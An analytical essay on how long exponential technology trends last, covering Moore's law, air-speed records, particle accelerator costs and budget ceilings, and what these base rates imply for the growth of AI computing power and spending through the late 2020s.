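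The futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for five technologies, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. The Technium describes the result as exponential growth for 109 years. In one series from AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, performance per dollar grew by 14.2 orders of magnitude in the 74 years from 1940, doubling about every 19 months. Starting in 1940 makes the growth look much more like a single exponential, because it leaves out the earlier decades of slower growth.

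### From propellers to jets and rockets

The air-speed record is a simpler case because a kilometre per hour always means the same thing. Propellers become inefficient as their tips approach the speed of sound, and propeller planes set their last outright record in 1939. Jets then took the record past 1,000 kilometres an hour in 1947. The trend lasted until 1976 if all aircraft are included, but only until 1939 if it is limited to propeller planes.

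Including rockets changes the answer again. The Technium retells a story in which the US Air Force plotted the speed of the fastest air vehicles in 1953 and concluded that a machine could reach orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. But the speed record had risen from 60 kilometres an hour in 1905 to 1,215 in 1953, or about 6 percent a year. At that rate, it would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 kilometres an hour, only around 2003. To get 1957, the forecasters must have assumed that speeds would grow faster than exponentially.

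### Six trends that grew faster than exponentially

Long records in information technology often bend upward in this way. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) analyses storage, data transmission and calculation speed, with one performance series and one cost series for each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. All six join different technologies, such as punch cards, magnetic tape and disks, and include only products that set a new record.

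Nagy and colleagues fitted a formula in which performance at time t is

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where α, β and λ are constants. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by |λ| × ln 2 years every year. In all six series λ was negative and statistically distinguishable from zero, so a constant doubling time did not fit any of them.

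Suppose, for example, that λ is −0.1 and performance doubles every 7 years in 1900. The doubling time then shrinks by about 0.7 years per decade, to 3.5 years in 1950. Performance grows about 930-fold in those 50 years, compared with about 140-fold at the original rate. The formula also implies that the doubling time reaches zero in 2001, when performance would be infinite. That is impossible, so any trend of this kind has to break before its doubling time reaches zero. For the real series, Nagy and colleagues could not estimate this date precisely enough to be useful.

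They also couldn't establish that the acceleration was continuous. Two exponentials joined at a single break scored better than one exponential in all six series, and slightly better than the smooth curve in five. That would be consistent with a history like Nordhaus's, in which a slow period gives way to a fast one. The curves fit the past almost equally well but "diverge wildly" when extended. The six series are far from independent, since they come in pairs and all belong to information technology. Part of the acceleration may reflect growing research budgets.

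The study is strong evidence against assuming that trends longer than about 50 years have a single fixed rate, at least in information technology. A rate measured over the whole record would be too fast for the early decades and too slow for the recent ones. Under the strictest definition, in which a trend lasts only as long as its rate stays the same, none of these century-long records is a single trend.

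### When joining is fair

Joining successive technologies into one series is reasonable when people want the function and don't care what performs it. Someone who buys calculations has no reason to prefer vacuum tubes to transistors. A forecaster in 1940 who tracked only relays would have seen that trend end within a few years and missed the progress that followed. The joined series is the right one for predicting what users will be able to do, provided that someone chose the unit in advance and it stays the same.

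Choosing the metric afterwards can make trends seem to last longer than they typically do. Chips have many properties that improved quickly at some point, including clock speed, component count and the size of the silicon wafers they come from. Suppose ten such metrics each have an independent 4 percent chance of stalling in any year. A metric chosen at the start has about a 20 percent chance of lasting 40 years, but the chance that at least one of the ten lasts that long is about 90 percent. Someone who looks back after 40 years for the "real" trend will therefore usually find one that never stalled.

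People can have good reasons to change metrics, so a rule against it would be hard to enforce. The Technium gives the example of digital cameras, whose pixel counts grew exponentially until buyers had enough pixels and began to care more about speed and performance in poor light. Cameras kept improving, but the pixel trend no longer measured what buyers wanted. If a study of how long trends last switched to low-light performance at that point, it would not record that a trend had ended. The same problem arises when researchers replace an AI benchmark that has become too easy.

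A fair count of lifetimes therefore needs rules that don't depend on how the trend turned out:

- Choose the metric and its unit before looking at how long the metric rose.
- Decide which technologies qualify, then include all of their products, even those that fall below the line.
- Date every product in the same way. By Tuomi's reckoning, memory chips with 16 kilobits belong in 1976 if availability counts, but perhaps in 1983 if the number shipped does. At one doubling every two years, that difference is worth a factor of 11.
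- When a new metric replaces an old one, measure the same products on both for several years. Without such an overlap, treat the new metric as a new trend. The old trend has ended if its metric had stopped improving, and is censored if people merely stopped measuring it.
- State how far the rate can change before the trend counts as broken.

The table shows three of the trends under a strict rule and a loose rule. The strict rule allows only one version of the metric, only one type of aircraft, and no clear change in rate for chips or computing. The loose rule allows any change in version, technology or rate as long as progress continues.

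| Trend | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | 7 years (1959–66), 8 years (1968–76), then about 20 years | at least 47 years (1959–2006) |
| Computing per dollar | about 40 years (1945–85) | at least 156 years (1850–2006) |
| Air-speed record | 36 years (1903–39) | 73 years (1903–76) |

The strict dates for chips come from Mollick, and those for computing from Nordhaus, who found that progress sped up again around 1985. The strict figure for aircraft is generous because it ignores changes in the rate of progress.

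The choice of rule affects hazard rates as well as lifetimes. Under the loose rule, Moore's law contributes 47 years of progress and no endings. Under the strict rule, it contributes two endings in about 35 years, a hazard rate of roughly 6 percent a year. One technology is far too small a sample for estimating a hazard rate, but under the strict rule even Moore's law, the most famous example of a trend that never stops, stopped twice in its first 20 years.

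## Do trends driven by rising spending end sooner?

A performance record can rise because engineers find better methods or because someone pays for a bigger machine. The two kinds of growth look alike on a chart, but spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, so growth that depends on rising spending must eventually slow.

### Splitting a trend into money and efficiency

The performance of a machine equals its cost multiplied by its performance per dollar. In logarithms the two parts add up:

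growth in performance = growth in spending + growth in performance per dollar.

Suppose a record grows at 0.30 a year, of which 0.20 comes from larger budgets and 0.10 from efficiency. To see how long this can last, let s be the share of the economy that now pays for such machines, and c the largest share anyone would pay. If spending grows at a rate g and the economy at a rate y, the share after t years is s · exp((g − y)t). It reaches the ceiling c after

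T = ln(c/s)/(g − y).

If spending's current share of the economy is a hundredth of the ceiling and the economy grows at 0.03 a year, spending reaches the ceiling after T = ln(100)/0.17, or 27 years. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, so the record's growth rate falls from 0.30 to 0.13 and its doubling time lengthens from 2.3 years to 5.3. The trend ends at that point if it is defined by a constant growth rate, but not if any improvement counts.

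Nobody knows the ceiling exactly, but errors in it have little effect on the formula's result. Doubling the ceiling adds only four years in this example. Errors in the growth rate of spending matter more. If spending grew at 0.10 instead of 0.20, it would take 66 years to reach the same ceiling.

### Particle accelerators

Accelerators drive particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, estimate that beam energy grew by a factor of about 33 per decade over six decades, or a doubling every two years. A series of technologies produced this growth, each levelling off as the next took over.

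The physicist Maury Tigner compared the growth in energy with the fall in its cost twice, in Tigner (1981), *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, and Tigner (2001), *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?* The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| Period | Energy | Cost per unit of energy | Cost per machine | Share of growth from spending |
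|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years to about 1980 | up 10,000,000-fold | down 1,000,000-fold | up 10-fold | 14% |
| 40 years to about 2000, before inflation | up 2,000-fold | down 10-fold | up 200-fold | 70% |
| 40 years to about 2000, after inflation | up 2,000-fold | down 100-fold | up 20-fold | 39% |

The last row uses Tigner's allowance of a factor of ten for inflation, but US consumer prices rose only about sixfold between 1960 and 2000. If we use the sixfold figure instead, spending accounts for 46 percent of the growth.

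The table makes the shift towards spending look larger than it was, because the first row measures beam energy and the others measure collision energy. When a fast beam hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward, so a 100-fold increase in beam energy gives only about ten times the collision energy. The 2,000-fold increase in collision energy is therefore equivalent to about a 4 million-fold increase in beam energy. Using beam energy lowers the share attributed to inflation-adjusted spending from 39 to 20 percent, so how far a trend counts as spending-driven depends partly on the metric.

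Colliding two beams head-on avoids this waste, which is why one famous cost forecast was far too high. In 1954 the physicist Enrico Fermi extrapolated energy and cost to an accelerator as large as the Earth. He predicted that physicists could build it in 1994 for $170 billion (Battaglia, 2007, *The International Linear Collider*). It would have produced collisions of 3 teraelectronvolts (TeV), according to Scientific American's *Next-Gen Particle Accelerators to Surpass Large Hadron Collider*. By 2012 the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had more than doubled that energy at a cost of about $10 billion. Fermi's cost estimate was about 17 times the LHC's cost even before adjusting for inflation, although his date was more than a decade too early.

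### When the money ran short

Tigner wrote in 2001 that collision energies in particle colliders had grown almost 100-fold every 25 years until about 1990, and then growth slowed sharply. The highest-energy American collider first reached 1.8 TeV in 1986. At the old pace, the record would have been about 200 TeV by 2012, but the LHC was running that year at about half of its 14 TeV design energy. Tigner blamed the slowdown on economic and social factors, because the technical limits for proton colliders were still hundreds of TeV.

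The ceiling formula gives roughly the right date for this slowdown. The Fermilab accelerator near Chicago, which began operating in 1972, originally cost $250 million, according to *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?* (Panofsky 1983). That is about $470 million in 1988 dollars, or $47 million a year if spread over a decade. *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider* (Webre 1988), a study for the US Congress, puts the US high-energy physics budget at $660 million in 1970 and $600 million in 1988, both in 1988 dollars. The accelerator therefore took about 7 percent of the yearly budget.

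For the ceiling, we can borrow an assumption from Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, that construction of the leading machine can take at most a third of the budget for about ten years. Tigner's 20-fold rise in machine costs over 40 years is a rate of 0.075 a year, while the budget shrank at about 0.005. With the physics budget in place of the economy,

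T = ln(0.33/0.07)/(0.075 + 0.005) ≈ 19 years,

which puts the ceiling at about 1991. This is an illustration rather than a successful forecast, since it uses a cost trend measured up to 2000 and a ceiling proposed in 2014.

The Superconducting Super Collider exceeded the spending ceiling. It was meant to reach 40 TeV, at an officially estimated cost of $4.4 billion (Webre). Construction would have cost about $600 million a year, as much as the entire US high-energy physics budget. Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) lists cost overruns, the lack of foreign contributions and the end of the Cold War among the causes, and concludes that the project was too expensive for any single nation. The LHC also went over budget, but it reused an existing tunnel and received money from more than 20 countries.

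Pooling budgets in this way raises the limit on spending. *Big and Small* (Ekers 2010) describes how sciences move from individual researchers to institutes, then to national and finally international facilities, each step removing a limit on resources. By Shiltsev's estimate, the world spent about $3 billion on particle physics in 2014, which was two to three times the American budget of 1988 after adjusting for inflation. Moving from the national budget to the world's would allow about 12 more years of growth at the rates above, but there is no larger budget to move to after that.

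On Shiltsev's assumption, the world could afford a machine costing about $10 billion. CERN's proposed successor to the LHC would cost about $19 billion (Feresin, 2026, *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*), and its funding is not settled.

Such ceilings are hard to identify in advance because they are political. In *Comparison of Colliding and Single Beam Proton Accelerators* (1965), the engineer William Brobeck wrote that a billion-dollar accelerator every ten years or so seemed "almost a trivial expense" beside the government's research budget. He predicted that funding would allow accelerator energies to keep rising for several decades. They rose for about 20 years. But Congress would not pay for the Super Collider, which was originally estimated to cost only a little over $1 billion in 1965 dollars.

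### Why efficiency slowed as well

The slowdown was sharper than the loss of budget growth alone would explain. Tigner's figures imply that energy per dollar grew at 0.115 a year after inflation. If that had continued, record energy should have kept growing at about that rate even if machines cost no more, but between 1986 and 2012 it grew at only about 0.06 a year.

One possible reason is that larger machines are cheaper per unit of energy, so part of the gain in efficiency came from the rising budgets themselves. Shiltsev fitted a simple formula to the costs of 17 large accelerators:

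cost = 2√(L/10 km) + β√(E/1 TeV) + 2√(P/100 MW),

in billions of 2014 dollars, where L is the length of tunnel, E the energy and P the electric power. The constant β depends on the technology and is 2 for superconducting magnets. Doubling all three quantities raises the cost by only 41 percent. A 100 TeV collider with a 100-kilometre tunnel and 400 megawatts of power comes out at $30 billion, about two and a half times what the formula gives for the LHC, for seven times the energy.

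If cost rises with the square root of energy, spending 20 times as much money buys 400 times as much energy with no improvement in technology. Better technology would then explain only a factor of five in Tigner's 2,000-fold increase, although the standard decomposition attributes a factor of 100 to efficiency. These gains from scale would have stopped when budgets stopped growing.

Panofsky described the costs differently. He wrote that cost rises roughly in proportion to energy for colliding proton beams, and with the square of energy for beams on stationary targets. On his account, bigger machines bring no savings per unit of energy, no known technology promised to change that, and the past gains came from inventions. Shiltsev's formula draws on a wider set of machines and includes fixed costs such as management and design, but ten of its 17 machines were proposals or had never been completed,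 and it matches their costs only to within about 30 percent. We can't tell from these data how much of the efficiency came from scale, so it is safest to read the decomposition as a description of what happened, not as a prediction of what would have happened with smaller budgets.

### Supercomputers and tall structures

The largest supercomputers have also become much more expensive, but efficiency explains most of their progress. The Cray-1, from the 1970s, cost about $8 million and could perform up to 160 million operations a second. Frontier, which topped the world rankings in 2022, cost about $600 million and could perform 1.1 billion billion. After inflation, the price rose about 16-fold while the speed rose 7 billion-fold, so spending accounts for only about an eighth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If the price had never risen, speed would have grown more slowly but still extremely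 fast.

The same pattern holds for ordinary computers, with electricity in place of money. An article in Communications of the ACM cites data showing that from 1946 to 2009, computations per second grew about as fast as computations per kilowatt-hour, so the typical computer did not get faster by using ever more power. It also notes that growth in the fastest machines may be slowing because their market is slowing.

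Record structures are harder to classify. The record height barely rose between 1963 and 2009, when the Burj Khalifa ended the plateau. AI Impacts estimates that the skyscraper was also about 90 years ahead of the trend for building heights. Such a large jump after a long plateau suggests that builders already knew how to build higher but lacked a willing buyer. Without data on construction costs over time, however, we can't separate the effect of higher spending from that of better engineering.

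### Efficiency also needs growing inputs

A trend in performance per dollar can depend on rising spending too, if engineers need ever more research to keep it going. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured this for the version of Moore's law that tracks transistors per chip. They divided the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the transistor count kept doubling about every two years.

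Research productivity here means the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. With steady growth, an 18-fold rise in researchers means an 18-fold fall in productivity, or 6.8 percent a year. Depending on which spending counts, the fall ranges from 8-fold under the narrowest measure for the whole industry to 26-fold under the broadest. Similarly, yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but the research effort behind them grew between 3-fold and more than 20-fold from 1969, depending on the crop and the measure.

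A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that we shouldn't expect constant exponential growth by default. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so it is not surprising that the next doubling took many more researchers than the first. This is a fair objection to the idea that research has become worse, but it doesn't change the forecast, because the trend needed a growing supply of researchers on either view.

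If research effort had stopped growing in 2014 and productivity had kept falling by 6.8 percent a year, the transistor count would have been doubling only about every four years by 2024. If productivity instead falls only as engineers use up ideas, slower progress would also have slowed the fall in productivity, and the doubling time would have been about 3.3 years. In both cases, the trend would have slowed substantially but not stopped.

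Chip factories have become more expensive as well. Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, holds that the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, a rate of 0.17 a year. Transistors still became cheaper because the number each factory made grew faster than its cost. But few companies could afford the new factories, and by the early 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were making the most advanced processors.

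So the two kinds of trend differ only in degree. Accelerators took 20 times as much money per machine to achieve a 2,000-fold gain, while Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers to achieve a gain of about 3 million-fold.

### Do spending-driven trends stop more often?

The hindcasting studies and the AI Impacts catalogue of plateaus do not sort trends by how much of their growth came from spending, but the catalogue can be roughly sorted this way. Five of its 11 series are records that people mostly broke by building something larger or more expensive: manned altitude, land speed, structure height, accelerator energy and bridge span. The other six cover tractors, locomotives, steam plants, superconductors, light intensity and optical fibre.

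| | Five record series | Six other series |
|---|---|---|
| Years of progress | 224 | 237 |
| Stops | 9 | 9 |
| Stops per year of progress | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Average length of a plateau | 28 years | 14 years |
| Restarts per plateau year | 2.8% | 5.5% |

The two groups stopped at almost the same rate. But each group had only nine stops, so the true rate for the first could be anywhere from less than half to more than twice that of the second. The first group's plateaus lasted twice as long, which would make sense if progress can't resume until someone is willing to pay for it. With only seven restarts in each group, this difference could also be chance. The sorting also relied on judgement, because the catalogue has no spending data.

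The case that trends driven by rising spending end sooner therefore rests on arithmetic and a few case histories, of which accelerators are by far the best documented. The arithmetic shows that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, but not that budgets usually reach their limit before efficiency stops improving for other reasons.

There is also reason for caution in applying the cost databases to records of this kind, because they track efficiency, or what a dollar buys, and leave out the growth of budgets. Suppose efficiency growth and spending growth each have an independent 4 percent chance of ending in any year. Each has about a 45 percent chance of lasting 20 years, but the chance that both do is only about 20 percent. A forecaster who used the record of unit costs to predict whether the combined rate will stay constant would therefore be much too confident. The same forecaster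 would be too pessimistic about whether performance will still be improving at all, because there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of the two is still growing after 20 years.

### When falling costs pay for more spending

Budgets and efficiency are not always independent. If a product becomes cheaper and buyers respond by purchasing much more of it, total sales rise, and producers can afford more research and larger factories. Suppose, as in Nordhaus's model, that demand grows at a rate d by itself and by a further ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price. If prices fall at a rate a, then

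growth in total sales = (ε − 1) · a + d.

When ε is above 1, falling prices increase the money coming in.

The growth rates that Lafond and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how often this happened. Transistor prices fell at 0.498 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.582, so total spending on transistors grew at about 0.08. The same calculation gives about 0.19 for memory chips and 0.20 for solar modules. For milk it gives −0.01, so total spending did not grow as milk got cheaper.

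Transistor sales grew slightly faster than research effort, which Bloom and colleagues found grew at a rate of about 0.07 a year. The industry could therefore have paid for its 18-fold increase in research without spending a larger share of its revenue. But sales grew much more slowly than the cost of a factory under Rock's law, which helps explain why so few companies still build the most advanced factories.

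Higher collision energies bring in no sales, so each new particle accelerator depended on governments agreeing to pay more than before. Accelerators are therefore a poor guide to technologies with paying customers, including AI if its revenue keeps pace with its costs.

A growing market raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Suppose an industry's sales are 0.5 percent of the economy and grow at 0.08 a year, while the economy grows at 0.03. By the ceiling formula, sales would reach 5 percent of the economy after 46 years. If they grew at 0.20 a year instead, they would reach that share after 14 years.

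## What do the base rates imply for growth in AI computing power?

Total spending on solar modules grew at about 0.20 a year as they got cheaper. Spending on AI hardware is growing at about 0.5 a year, so it could reach a ceiling within years instead of decades. The table draws mainly on *Trends in AI*, a page that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. A frontier model here means one of the largest of its time, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

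| Metric | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a frontier language model | 5-fold | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | recent years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | since 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
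| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 2025, with similar plans for 2026 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Their plans for 2026, listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion.

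The figure for training runs is the least certain, because Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Final training runs also use only part of developers' computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies put much of it into experiments that test training methods. A developer's total computing power can therefore keep growing even if its largest training run doesn't.

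### More money or better chips?

Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in computing power used for training runs. Computing power grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, so spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale (1.25 out of 1.61, in natural logarithms). Some of that money pays for longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced the contribution of longer runs, growth in computing power would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

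Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures for chip spending and performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Adding up the quarters gives the following split.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | up 3.1-fold, to $120 billion | up 1.6-fold, to $196 billion |
| Performance per dollar | up 23% | up 91% |
| Computing power sold | up 3.8-fold | up 3.1-fold |
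| Share of growth from spending | 85% | 43% |

Total growth slowed only a little between the two years because Nvidia's new generation of chips, Blackwell, made up for much of a sharp fall in spending growth. If performance per dollar had improved in 2025 by its average of 49 percent, the computing power sold would have grown 2.4-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. A three-year record with one such jump is weak evidence for a long-run rate, and Epoch AI's 90 percent range runs from 36 to 66 percent a year. But a longer comparison supports the average of about 49 percent a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which works out to about the same annual rate.

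### From sixfold growth to 2.5-fold

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This trend break roughly doubled the doubling time, from less than five months to nine, but each year's sales still far exceeded the last. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for three years would have expected 216-fold growth, compared with about 16-fold at the newer rate.

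Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, which were not yet in the sales data.

Other series show no such break:

- An earlier version of the chip data, from January 2026, tracks the total computing power available instead of each quarter's additions. Epoch AI fitted a single trend to it, of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A total reacts slowly to a change in what is added to it.
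- Epoch AI's older series for Nvidia chips alone grew 2.3-fold a year from 2019. Compared with that rate, 2023 looks like a brief surge after ChatGPT's release, and growth since then looks like a return to normal.
- The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3.3-fold a year, but the series starts after the break.
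- Training runs of frontier language models show one steady rate since 2020.

Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in the computing power used to train frontier models had also slowed earlier, to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. The date and size of the change depend on which models are included. One possible explanation is that early deep-learning experiments used much less computing power than existing hardware could provide, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Training runs beyond about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters.

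The trend also broke upward in 2012. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018, found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. Growth in training compute has therefore lasted since 1959 on the loosest definition. On the strictest, the 2012 trend lasted about six years and the current one is six to eight years old.

### Earlier forecasts of the end

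The 3.4-month doubling time equals more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI thought this growth could continue for "several more years" and that absolute limits were far off, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as expecting the growth to last five more years.

The trend was ending at about the time OpenAI described it. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from late 2017, a training run would have used about 9 × 10²⁸ operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, about 1/4,500 as many. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's trend line ended at AlphaGo Zero, which needed an unusual amount of computing power because it generated its own training data by playing simulated games. Epoch AI leaves it out of its preferred trend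 for that reason.

Carey estimated how long the 2018 trend could last before it became unaffordable. He started from a cost of $10 million for the largest experiment and estimated that costs would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, they would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1 percent of US output, in five to six years. Specialised chips might add another three or four years, so he put the overall limit at 3.5 to 10 years.

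Carey presented these figures as upper bounds, so the early slowdown doesn't contradict him. But the budget ceiling didn't cause the slowdown. In late 2021, three years after the slowdown, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the cost of training a trillion-parameter language model at about $19 million, a thousandth of Carey's lower ceiling.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser repeated the exercise in CSET's *AI and Compute* (2022). They calculated that the cost of a model on the 3.4-month trend would exceed US GDP in June 2026. If chips' performance per dollar doubled every two years, this would be delayed only until May 2027. They concluded, correctly, that the trend would slow rather than end abruptly, and that it might already have slowed. They also expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in computing power. Efficiency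 did improve, but the computing power used in frontier training runs has also grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

In 2022, Epoch AI redid Carey's calculation with its own, slower trend, a doubling every six months. It gave a 75 percent weight to the trend lasting about 8 more years, 20 percent to about 12 and 5 percent to about 18. The shortest of these periods ends in 2030, so it is too early to check them. Epoch also projected that the largest training run in 2025 would take about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The largest run that Epoch lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, six times the central projection and well above the top of the range. The projection was too low partly because growth in the simulations starts to slow in the first year.

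A simple extrapolation did better over a shorter period. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Epoch AI showed that fourfold annual growth from there gives 10²⁵ by the release of GPT-4, against an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, and 4 × 10²⁵ by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, against an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI made this check in hindsight, and estimates of the growth rate available in mid-2020 ranged from about threefold to sevenfold a year. Even so, the errors were far smaller than the factor of 4,500 above. Together, the two results suggest that a rate measured over a few unusual years is a poor guide, and that we can't tell when growth will slow by calculating a distant ceiling.

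### The ceiling with current spending

The ceiling calculation is more useful now than in 2018 because spending is much closer to any plausible limit. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion that year, which is almost 1 percent of world output, or about 3 percent of US output. Capital spending on AI alone is therefore approaching the figure OpenAI used in 2018 for global spending on all computer hardware.

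Suppose spending is 1 percent of world output at the end of 2026 and keeps growing by 70 percent a year, a rate of 0.53. If the world economy grows at 0.05 a year before inflation, spending reaches a ceiling of c percent after

T = ln(c/1)/(0.53 − 0.05).

The table shows the result in years for three ceilings and three rates of spending growth. The fastest rate, 170 percent, is roughly the rate needed for the computing power sold to grow fourfold a year, assuming average gains in chip performance per dollar.

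| Ceiling, as a share of world output | Spending grows 25% a year | 70% a year | 170% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 9.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 13.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

The dates for reaching the ceiling range from 2027 to 2040. At the current growth rate, they fall between 2028 and 2031, and doubling the ceiling adds only 1.4 years. Slower spending growth, as in the 25 percent column, would delay reaching the ceiling, but that slowdown would itself be a break from the present trend.

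Nobody knows which ceiling is right. Carey's precedents were the Manhattan Project, which peaked at about 1 percent of US output, and the Apollo programme, which peaked at about 0.5 percent. Both were government projects without customers. A ceiling of several percent is easier to imagine for AI because AI companies have revenue that has grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AI could also raise the ceiling in dollar terms by speeding up the economy. If world output grew at 0.20 a year, which would be extraordinary, spending would take 4.9 years instead of 3.3 to reach 5 percent of it.

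Reaching the ceiling would slow growth but not stop it. If spending grew only as fast as the economy while chips kept improving at their recent pace, the computing power sold would double about every 1.6 years. If chips improved by 30 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for a longer historical period, it would double about every 2.2 years.

Frontier developers face a second limit, because they can't use more chips than exist. Their training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of computing power only while they can take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Suppose their share was 20 percent and their computing power grows fourfold a year. If the world's total triples each year, as it did in 2025, the two companies would need all of it by the middle of 2031,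 after 5.6 years. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, the rate in a November 2026 headline from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, they would reach that point by late 2029. Other developers want chips too, so their growth would have to slow earlier.

### Power, packaging and borrowing

Companies may be unable to build computing capacity as fast as their budgets allow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), growth in computing power per frontier model could continue at current rates until around 2030 without reaching fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy production. But local shortages can slow growth well before it reaches those limits.

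In 2025, the bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The International Energy Agency still listed packaging and memory as constraints in November 2026, along with power equipment and grid connection delays. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that not all will go ahead.

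Shortages of this kind usually delay growth rather than end it permanently. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. Suppliers can add packaging lines when prices justify it. A shortage can still lower the growth rate for several years, which would count as a break under the strict definition. It also raises prices. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, so a developer's dollar bought less even though new chips were better.

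The financial limit is closer. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, the companies need savings, loans or new shares to keep increasing their spending. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes financial trouble at one firm more likely to spread to others.

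Borrowing lets spending exceed income for a while, but lenders can stop lending much faster than engineers exhaust ways to improve the technology. The Superconducting Super Collider, which ended when Congress cut its funding, is a partial precedent. AI spending comes from many independent sources, so a single cancellation would do less damage, but the companies borrow in the same markets and would all be hurt if investors lost confidence.

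### Deliberate pauses

A developer can also slow down by choice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.) He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

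A one-off delay of six weeks would barely show in the data. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the delay would leave a training run about 17 percent below the trend line, far less than the ordinary differences between models. If other developers carry on, the frontier may not be delayed at all. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

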